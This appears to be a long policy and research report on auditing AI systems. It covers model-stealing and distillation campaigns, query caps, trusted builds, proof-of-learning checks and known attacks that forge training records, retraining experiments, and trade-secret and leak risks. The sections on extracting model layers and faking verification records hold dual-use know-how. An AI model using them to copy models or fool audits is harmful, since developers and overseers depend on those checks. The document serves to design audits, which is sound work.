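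Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) published the first precise results on large commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They targeted the layer that turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries like the reordering above. They also confirmed that the two models' internal states are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, respectively. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the exact width and estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000.

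An ordinary customer could therefore learn a detail of the model's structure that the developer had not disclosed. But the layer holds only a small part of the weights. In a model with seven billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it would hold 131 million of them, or about 2%.

Other researchers have copied models' behaviour without copying their weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others. The researchers paid to query models from OpenAI and Cohere, then trained versions of BERT to give the same numbers. The imitations were accurate and cheap to make. They also trained one model on outputs from both companies' models, which is a step towards a successor.

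### Distillation and the disputes over it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor's model cheaply. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 580 chip-hours, or $1,200, which is 1% of the cost of training such a model from scratch on two trillion tokens. The company would have to start from a model that already handles language, but it can download one for free.

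OpenAI has complained about distillation by competitors since early 2025. In February 2026, according to Just Security, it told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. In a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids using its outputs to build imitation frontier models. Google reported frequent attempts to extract its Gemini model's abilities but did not name anyone.

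The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers on reasoning, coding and tool use. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June about a larger campaign by Alibaba, which Lawfare says ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, added more cases and much higher numbers.

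| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
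| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

Some of the exchanges counted here had other purposes. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and development, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

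Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well, saying it had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

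In July, a Moonshot employee responded to a White House adviser's accusation that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. The employee pointed out that Fable 5 was released publicly on 1 July, only about two weeks before K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also said that the US officials had offered no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

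The short interval is good evidence that Moonshot did not train K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out using them in the last stages of training, which can take days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

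Earlier that month, a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), had backed the companies. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

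The agencies' account has some weak points. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5. But Anthropic's September report says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and it attributes the Fable attempt it describes to Zhipu.

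Large-scale harvesting very probably took place, since several American developers independently reported it and Anthropic traced accounts to particular companies. It is much less clear how much the harvesting contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the September campaigns collected, but gives no figures. Nobody has published a comparison of an accused company's model trained with and without the harvested answers.

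### Exposure by combination

The table shows what each part or combination of parts allows. Training costs are calculated with round figures of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

| What the auditor has | Exact copy | Equivalent system | Successor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including the structure | Yes | Not needed | By further training only | Hardware to run it: about $50 an hour for a trillion weights |
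| Black-box queries | Only of very simple models | Yes for small or narrow models; a partial imitation of a frontier model | Answers can serve as training data | About $300,000 for ten million long answers, plus training |
| Black-box queries and probabilities | As above, and one layer of some language models | As above, with fewer queries | As above | Under $20 for that layer of ada or babbage; an estimated $2,000 at most for gpt-3.5-turbo |
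| Data and procedure | No, except with special software | Yes | Yes | $117,000 for a small language model; $139 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Data alone | No | Yes, if standard methods work | Some help | A training run and the search for a recipe |
| Procedure alone | No | Only with comparable data | Much help | Data and a training run |
| Structure alone | No | Only with comparable data and a recipe | Some help | Data, a recipe and a training run |

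### Capping an auditor's queries

Any customer of a commercial model already has black-box access, so an auditor with an ordinary account and its usual limits adds no new risk for the developer. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that such access lets people infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and distil frontier models. The risk grows if the auditor can query the model more or faster than customers can, or see outputs that they can't.

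Many audits need few queries. Goyal and colleagues simulated an audit of how differently small classifiers treated two groups, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. They used at most 3,000 queries per model to detect lies by four language models. The smallest campaign Anthropic alleged involved 50 times that maximum, and the largest about 50,000 times.

But real audits usually cover more than one question. An auditor who investigated 50 questions about a chatbot, with 3,000 queries for each, would make 150,000 queries, as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A query cap low enough to prevent any useful distillation could therefore prevent a broad audit too. The cap would most harm fairness audits, where Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model.

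Developers can also look for distillation in the pattern of queries. Anthropic says that distillation stands out by its huge volume, repetitive structure and focus on a few valuable abilities. But an audit can look similar, because an auditor of the applicant tool may submit the same application thousands of times with different first names. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. If a developer did this and its software mistook the auditor for a distiller, the auditor would unknowingly test altered answers. The developer should therefore exempt the auditor's account from such measures and confirm this in writing.

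A query cap is easier to enforce on an auditor than on a distiller, because an auditor has a known identity and a contract, and the developer can count every query. The June accusation against Alibaba implies about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a single user, so a per-account limit would have achieved little.

Extra outputs can matter as much as volume. To estimate a probability *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, someone who sees only the model's choices needs about

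*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*<sup>2</sup>

repeated queries. If a chatbot answers "yes" 30% of the time, finding this out to within one percentage point takes about 8,000 queries. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs one. A cap of 8,000 queries therefore means something quite different once the developer adds probabilities. Access to a model's full reasoning raises a similar problem, since Anthropic now gives customers only a summary, partly to make the transcripts less useful for distillation.

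The developer and the auditor can use the same formula to set a cap. Suppose the auditor expects the applicant tool to recommend about 30% of men and 20% of women, and wants to estimate each rate to within two percentage points. That takes about 2,000 applications from men and 1,500 from women, so a cap of 5,000 would leave room for follow-up tests. The auditor needs only the recommendations for this, so the developer can withhold the scores.

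If the tool is a logistic regression with 20 inputs, neither measure protects it well. An auditor who sees the scores can recover its 21 learned values with 21 queries, well under the cap. Without the scores, recovering those values to three digits each takes at least 210 yes-or-no answers, but even several times that many would fit under the cap. Any employer who uses the tool could copy it the same way, so the audit adds little to the risk its maker already takes by selling it.

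## Why an auditor might want to rebuild a system

An auditor who receives all four parts has only the developer's word that they belong together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that developers who report their own training data could falsify it. The maker of the applicant tool, for example, could hand over a balanced dataset and a careful training procedure, along with a model it had trained on other data. The auditor could study each part separately without noticing the mismatch. To detect it, the auditor has to run the procedure on the data and compare the result with the deployed model, which requires all four parts.

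The best argument for full pipeline access is that an auditor who cannot test how the parts of a system connect has little hope of ruling out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance, and at the highest the auditor can rule out such deception. They consider neither that level nor the one below it feasible yet.

An auditor might rebuild a system to check that the deployed system is the one the developer described, to check that the declared data and procedure produced it, or to find the cause of a behaviour. To find a cause, the auditor would leave out a suspect ingredient, retrain, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

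### Trusted builds of voting and gambling machines

Examiners of voting machines in the United States already build the machines' software themselves. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, calls this a "trusted build" and sets out the steps in its certification manual. The manufacturer gives its source code to an accredited test laboratory. The laboratory reviews the code and records a file signature for each module, a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It then wipes a computer, installs the build tools, loads the reviewed code and compiles it into the program that the voting machines will run. At least two witnesses take part, one from the laboratory and one from the manufacturer.

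After certification, the laboratory deposits the source code, the build environment and the finished program in a repository approved by the commission. Election officials can then compare the signature of the software on their machines with that of the certified version. Manufacturers can mark trade secrets in their submissions so that the commission withholds them from public-records requests.

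Gambling regulators ask for similar material. Under Regulation 14 of the Nevada Gaming Commission, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new machine submits the finished software and the source code of any program written specifically for gambling devices. Examiners can then check whether the finished software matches the source code. State law limits what the regulators may disclose.

Manufacturers can give an examiner everything needed to build a product without making any of it public. But compiling a program takes minutes or hours, and the same code and tools can produce an identical file. The laboratory's build of a voting system also becomes the certified version, so it doesn't have to match an earlier build by the manufacturer. An auditor could do the same for the applicant tool by training the final version and giving it to the maker to deploy, but training a frontier model costs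 too much for this.

File signatures carry over to AI more easily. An auditor who has tested a model can record the signature of its weights, filters and standing instructions, and later compare it with the signature of the system serving customers. This achieves the first purpose without training a model, as long as the auditor can compute the second signature on the developer's machines rather than receive it by email.

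### Checking a training run in segments

A full rerun is a poor way to achieve the second purpose, even for an auditor who can afford it. Two runs of the same training procedure usually end with different weights, so the auditor could not tell whether a difference came from rounding or from undeclared data. Rounding errors have little time to grow over a few training steps, so the auditor can instead start from weights that the developer saved during training, repeat the next few steps and compare the results closely.

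Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a method. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by outside contractors. The method has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the settings and the examples used at each step.
2. The developer encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The record includes signatures of the data, so the developer cannot substitute other examples later.
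3. The auditor checks the starting weights. They should look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
4. The auditor picks some segments, loads the saved weights at the start of each, and runs the *k* steps on the recorded examples.
5. The auditor compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved, and rejects the record if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

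The third step matters because a developer could train on undeclared data first and declare only the data it used afterwards. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, recommends proof-of-learning for this reason.

To restart a training run, a developer must have saved more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else is needed, including the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the state of the random-number generator and the current position in the data.

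For the comparison, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide the error by the distance that the weights travelled:

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*<sub>end</sub>‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*<sub>start</sub>‖,

where *w*<sub>start</sub> and *w*<sub>end</sub> are the developer's saved weights and *ŵ* is the auditor's result. An honest segment gives a value near 0. If the developer skipped the segment and saved the same weights twice, *e* is exactly 1. The tolerance has to lie somewhere in between, and for one type of image model it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because the chips did not repeat their own arithmetic exactly. One faked run passed because the auditor drew a segment in which the developer had really computed 35 of the 50 steps. Its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

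### Attacks and repairs

Jia and colleagues had the auditor rerun the largest updates in each pass through the data because they expected faked records to contain suspicious jumps. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a valid record with much less computation than training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that shorter segments would stop that attack, but they also found others that needed less computation and worked more generally. These attacks exploited the tolerance and the auditor's predictable choice of segments. The researchers concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning finds its solutions.

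Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. Their method is meant to catch even a developer willing to spend more on the deception than on honest training. It starts by computing the random seed from signatures of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character in one example changes both. A developer can no longer design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it cannot know what the weights will be when each example comes up.

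The second tool relies on a model's short-term memorization of its training data. The model's error on the examples in a segment drops in the weights saved right after that segment, then partly rises again. If the error doesn't drop, the developer probably did not train on those examples at that point. An auditor can test this on 1% of the examples in every segment, and needs to rerun only the segments that look suspicious.

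In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, these tests detected records spliced together from two runs, invented intermediate weights, and segments where the developer had secretly left out data. The memory test did not detect added data, because the auditor cannot test for examples that the developer has not declared. Rerunning the affected segment revealed the added data, but the auditor first had to find that segment. The method can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, as well as small direct edits to the weights. Its protection against forged datasets does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. This gap is serious because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for the last stages of training.

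Later work has mostly tried to make the tolerance harder to exploit or to remove it, since a developer has no margin in which to hide a change when results must match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer store rounding decisions so that an auditor with different chips can follow them. *Verde* (2025) introduced the reproducible arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues later used for OPEN-1B. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit.

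*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts some variation but compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, instead of the weights. It measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips and rejects anything outside that range. None of the simulated attacks succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule. The same attacker got past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each.

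### How many segments to check

The auditor should draw the segments at random, and only after the developer has committed to the complete record. If the developer faked a share *s* of the segments and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of drawing at least one fake is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An auditor needs to check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake, however long the run is. For OPEN-1B, whose makers saved the weights every 100 steps, 29 segments are less than 4% of training. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 1,000 segments, checking 29 would cost about $4 million, compared with $139 million for the whole run.

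Saving the model more often would reduce the compute needed to rerun each segment, but storage soon becomes a problem. Saving a trillion-parameter model 10,000 times takes 20 million gigabytes for the weights alone. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by randomly choosing which segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the developer delete the rest. But if the total number of checks is fixed, a developer who has seen all the draws can fake the rest of the training without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability.

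The auditor must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the deployed model. Otherwise the developer could submit an accurate record of one run and deploy the model from another.

Logs are a poor guide to which training steps to check. When Nguyen and colleagues faked part of a run by replaying genuine training statistics with a little noise, their best detector did barely better than chance. Xia and colleagues focused most of their checks on steps with unusual reported values. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the trainer had changed the learning rate, but increased it by 38% in a case where the trainer had skipped updates. Steps that look unusual deserve extra checks, but only in addition to a random sample.

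The table compares what the checks cost.

| Method | What someone recomputes | Added cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Errors on 1% of the examples | 1.3% of training, plus any reruns | Language models with up to 1 billion parameters |
| Su and colleagues | Random intervals | 14.3% of training, after a one-time calibration | Language, vision and diffusion models |
| Liu and Sharma | 1% of updates | Up to 19% more training time | Language models with up to 2 billion parameters |
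| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 segments of 50 steps | 2% to 13% of a retraining, plus a full reference run | Models with up to 500,000 parameters |
| *Verde* | The entire run, on at least one more server | At least 100% of training, and about 60% overhead for exact arithmetic | A Llama model with 1 billion parameters |

In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma have the developer's machines replay training updates while a sealed program signs the results, which works only if the developer cannot tamper with that program. The method almost always detected added data at the amounts known to corrupt a model, but they had spread the data evenly over the run. Data concentrated in a few updates would be harder to detect. If each altered update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that at least one of ten is replayed is only about 10%.

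A random check that covers only a small share of the training segments will probably miss a single altered one. If an auditor checks 29 of 1,000 segments, one altered segment escapes 97% of the time, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Their answer is to have many volunteers each replay different steps of OPEN-1B until together they have covered the whole run. This amounts to a full rerun, and it works only because everything about the model is public.

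Nobody has published a check of this kind on a frontier training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that partial reruns in a data centre trusted by both sides were one to five years away. Cryptographic proofs could hide the data from the auditor, but they are still far too slow for large models.

### Retraining to find causes

For the third purpose, the auditor deliberately changes the recipe. Suppose the applicant tool recommends women less often than men, and the auditor suspects that one former recruiter's hiring decisions are the cause. The auditor trains several versions with that recruiter's records and several without, replacing the removed records with others to keep the dataset the same size. The auditor then measures the gap between men's and women's recommendation rates in each version and averages it within each set. The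 difference between the two averages is the estimated effect of the records.

One version of each would not be enough, because the gap also varies with the random seed. To detect a difference *d* between two averages with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

*n* = 16 × σ<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>

versions in each group, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If the gap varies by two percentage points between seeds and the auditor wants to detect an effect of four points, four versions per group are enough. An effect of one point takes 64. Even 128 versions of the applicant tool might take only a few hours on a laptop, but no auditor could train 128 frontier models, or probably even two.

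Retraining can also mislead an auditor. If two recruiters had the same prejudice, removing only one recruiter's records might change the system little, and the auditor could wrongly clear both. The auditor should therefore also retrain the system without either recruiter's records.

With large models, the auditor can often avoid starting from scratch. If the suspect data entered during fine-tuning, the auditor can go back to the weights saved before that stage and repeat the stage without the data. Repeating the extra reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1, for example, would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Data from the main training run is harder to test. A smaller model trained on the same mixture can help, but only if it shows the behaviour too. Otherwise, the auditor learns nothing about the large model by removing the data from the small one.

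### Which questions need a full rebuild

Most audit questions don't require a rebuild. The auditor can find out whether the applicant tool disadvantages women by testing its behaviour directly. A successful rebuild would not help answer that question, because a tool trained exactly as declared on prejudiced decisions would pass every rerun. Similarly, Xia and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect harmful data that the trainer openly declares. Cen and Alur add that full access is often unnecessary because an audit procedure that works across many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each one.

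Partial reruns can show whether the declared data and procedure produced the model, at least when the auditor is looking for large deviations. They also require much less of the training data. If the developer goes through the data once and the auditor reruns 4% of the steps, the auditor needs about 4% of the examples and only signatures of the rest. The weights are harder to protect, because a copy saved near the end of training is almost as valuable as the finished model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that an auditor can use its method on a closed model only if the developer trusts them with the weights.

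The auditor may not need a large cluster either. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment of training on its own chips, saving the weights more often. The auditor could then pick a shorter segment within it, and the two could repeat this until the segment is small enough for the auditor to check. The same method could work for finding causes if the developer retrained without the suspect data and the auditor spot-checked that run like any other.

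Two remaining questions seem to require rerunning the whole pipeline. The first is whether anyone added a few undeclared examples to a model's training data. Checking a sample of segments will probably miss them, so only an exact replay of every step can rule this out, and the developer has to plan for that replay before training begins. The second is whether something in the main training data caused a behaviour that appears only in the full-size model. An auditor can answer both questions for a small model. For a frontier model, only the developer or a government could pay to answer the second, and the developer could do the retraining without handing over the data.

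## Why developers resist giving the full combination

Cen and colleagues expect companies to refuse auditors unfettered access, because it would mean giving up trade secrets, losing a competitive advantage and "inviting scrutiny of company practices". Developers themselves talk mostly about secrecy, and their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The four parts contain much of the company's advantage over its rivals.
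2. Someone who held all of them could rebuild the system or help a rival build a better one.
3. Leaks are likely enough to matter, and nobody can undo them.
4. An auditor can answer the important questions with less.

Together, these arguments would rule out giving any auditor the full combination, but they are only partly supported. Developers have good evidence that the parts are valuable but much less evidence that auditors would leak them, and narrower access is enough for many audits but not for all.

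### Which parts are worth most to a rival

For a frontier developer, the training procedure is probably the most sensitive part. Cen and colleagues thought it the most likely to reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic has since published supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, a rival could not catch up just by using the same number of chips.

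Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. The improvement must have come mainly from the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. A rival who learned how Anthropic ran those stages could try the same methods on its own model.

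An outside estimate gives a rough idea of what such knowledge is worth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical study from December 2025, is one of several attempts to separate the effect of better methods on AI progress from that of more chips. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about √6, or 2.4, times as much computing to match a competitor's model. If the competitor's training run cost $139 million, the slower developer would have to spend about $340 million. This overstates the value of any one company's secrets, because some of the gains come from published methods that everyone can use. Measures of this kind also tend to count better data as algorithmic progress.

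Know-how can determine which of the leading frontier companies is ahead, because they all have large numbers of chips. Much of a company's advantage may nonetheless lie outside the four parts, in its chips, staff and customers, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The trained model comes second because a stolen copy, though it works immediately, loses value as newer models replace it, whereas lessons about training carry over to those newer models. The weights are also easier to guard, since nobody can memorise 2,000 gigabytes. By contrast, the setting that fixed the rounding problem in OPEN-1B fits in a sentence, and an evaluator who has read such a sentence still knows it when the audit ends.

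The order is different for the maker of the applicant tool. Its training methods are standard, and its most valuable asset is probably several years of hiring records that competitors cannot get. The table gives a rough ranking for both companies, with 1 as the most sensitive.

| Part | Frontier developer | Maker of the applicant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | 1: useful for future models and easy to remember | 4: mostly standard methods |
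| Trained model | 2: a copy works immediately but soon goes out of date | 2: a copy is cheap to run, though customers can already imitate the tool |
| Training data | 3: much of it is public, but selecting and generating the rest is expensive | 1: rivals have no easy way to get the same records |
| Untrained model | 4: often close to published designs, though a new design can save a lot of computing | 3: the division into job categories may be the maker's own idea |

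Developers may decide to share even highly sensitive information. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that disclosing the company's figures harmed its competitive position but thought the issue had become important enough to justify disclosure.

### Whether training data is a trade secret

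The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of training data, denies that this data is secret. Its *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* compares datasets to flour, eggs and water, and argues that the secrets lie in how the chef combines and cooks them. It also points out that many AI systems learned from the same sources, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

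The comparison to a can of Coke works for the high-level description of the datasets that the coalition wants, but not for an auditor who receives the data itself. The can lists the ingredients without their exact proportions, while the full dataset reveals the proportions too. The *LinMix* and Olmo 3 projects found that searching for good proportions and generating synthetic data can both take a lot of computing, which anyone with the finished files could skip.

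US courts have also protected collections of public information. Gatto (2026) describes two cases in *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?*. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a database assembled from public sources was a trade secret because its owner had compiled it by confidential methods. In 2024, another appeals court held that a database of insurance rates could be a trade secret even though anyone could obtain the individual quotes. By the same reasoning, a developer's secret selection of public web pages could be a trade secret if it gave the developer an advantage.

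A developer has a weak case for hiding the names of its main data sources, but a much better one for withholding the complete dataset. Auditors who only need to know where the data came from should ask for a description of the data.

### What an auditor could do with all four

An auditor who already has the weights has little reason to rebuild the system, so the greater danger to a developer is that what the auditor learns will reach a company with the chips and staff to use it.

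Whether that is likely depends on the auditor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, does not sell a competing model. But according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with Accenture, a consultancy with many corporate clients, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which trains its own models and hosts other people's. Either could pass on information without intending any harm. A consultant who has seen one company's solution to a training problem may find it hard to ignore when another client has the same problem.

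Cheaper training also means more companies could use a leaked procedure. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's compute figures are bad news for plans to publish algorithms safely by monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, more groups of chips are large enough. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so its most capable ones may have used more. Even so, many large companies could afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

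Receiving all four parts would help a rival in one way that the procedure alone would not. If the material included weights saved during training, the rival could test its own version of the code by repeating a few training steps and comparing the weights, as an auditor does to test a training run. The OPEN-1B team might have found the error in its low-precision code sooner with this test. But an experienced rival could do without the test and would gain much of the benefit from the procedure alone.

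### How likely leaks are

The fear of leaks has grown since companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic named its first in September 2026. Two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

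Two measures under discussion would reduce the risk but make the audit worse. Employees of the AI company might watch the embedded team at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might have to stay away from others during that time. Staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. An evaluator who can't work at two companies at once will find it harder to compare them, and few people have the necessary skills. The ban also would not cover an evaluator who finishes at one company and joins its rival a month later.

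The companies' position was already changing when the story appeared. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

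On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the company supplied the six evaluators with equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require redactions. Anthropic had evidently concluded that it could manage the risk of letting outsiders see a great deal, at least when it knew the evaluators and they worked on its equipment.

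Whether six more people matter depends on how many already know the secrets. Suppose 500 employees know important parts of a developer's training procedure, and each has a 0.5% chance of taking something valuable to a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup> = 91.8%.

Adding six evaluators who are as trustworthy as employees raises the chance of a leak to 92.1%. If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the chance would be 94.0%. These inputs are invented, and a company that limits its secrets to 20 people would see a much larger relative increase. But a developer whose employees regularly leave for competitors already accepts a lot of this risk.

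Developers can reply that an auditor with all four parts sees more than most employees do. An engineer who cleans data may know little about reinforcement learning, while the auditor can see how the whole pipeline fits together. Employees also often own shares, which gives them a reason to protect the company's secrets. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate, which makes them more independent but removes that incentive.

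There is little evidence about leaks by auditors. None of the AI lawsuits that Gatto describes involves an auditor. Most concern former employees, and one concerns a customer accused of reverse engineering software it had licensed. Outside evaluators can also make leaks less likely. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix weaknesses that a thief might have used.

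### Trade secret law and confidential disclosure

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. No registration is necessary. Gatto lists three things that the owner must prove under US federal law and similar state laws:

- the information has commercial value because of its secrecy and is not generally known;
- the owner took reasonable steps to protect it;
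- someone acquired it by improper means, or used or disclosed it without authorisation.

Improper means of acquiring a trade secret include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of confidentiality. A developer can therefore show its training procedure to an auditor without losing protection if the auditor has agreed to keep it confidential. If the auditor sells the procedure to a rival, the developer can sue the auditor, and also the rival if it knew where the information came from. Without a duty of confidentiality, sharing the procedure could destroy the developer's claim to secrecy.

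Developers also have a legal reason to insist on restrictions, because they must take reasonable steps to protect their files. If a developer let auditors copy those files freely, a court might later decide that it had not done enough. Supervision, company laptops and signed agreements help a developer show that it took reasonable steps.

Black-box access is unlikely to reveal a trade secret if the auditor sees only what every customer sees, because features that a product exposes to its users are usually not trade secrets. US law generally allows buyers to study a product they obtained honestly, though a contract can forbid it.

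Legal protection does not remove developers' fear that competitors will copy their methods, partly because misuse is hard to prove. Competitors keep their training procedures secret, so a developer may never learn that one of them has adopted its methods. If it does find out, the competitor can claim independent discovery, which is a valid defence. In February 2026 a federal court dismissed xAI's complaint that former employees had taken its secrets to OpenAI. The court held that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets, but it allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

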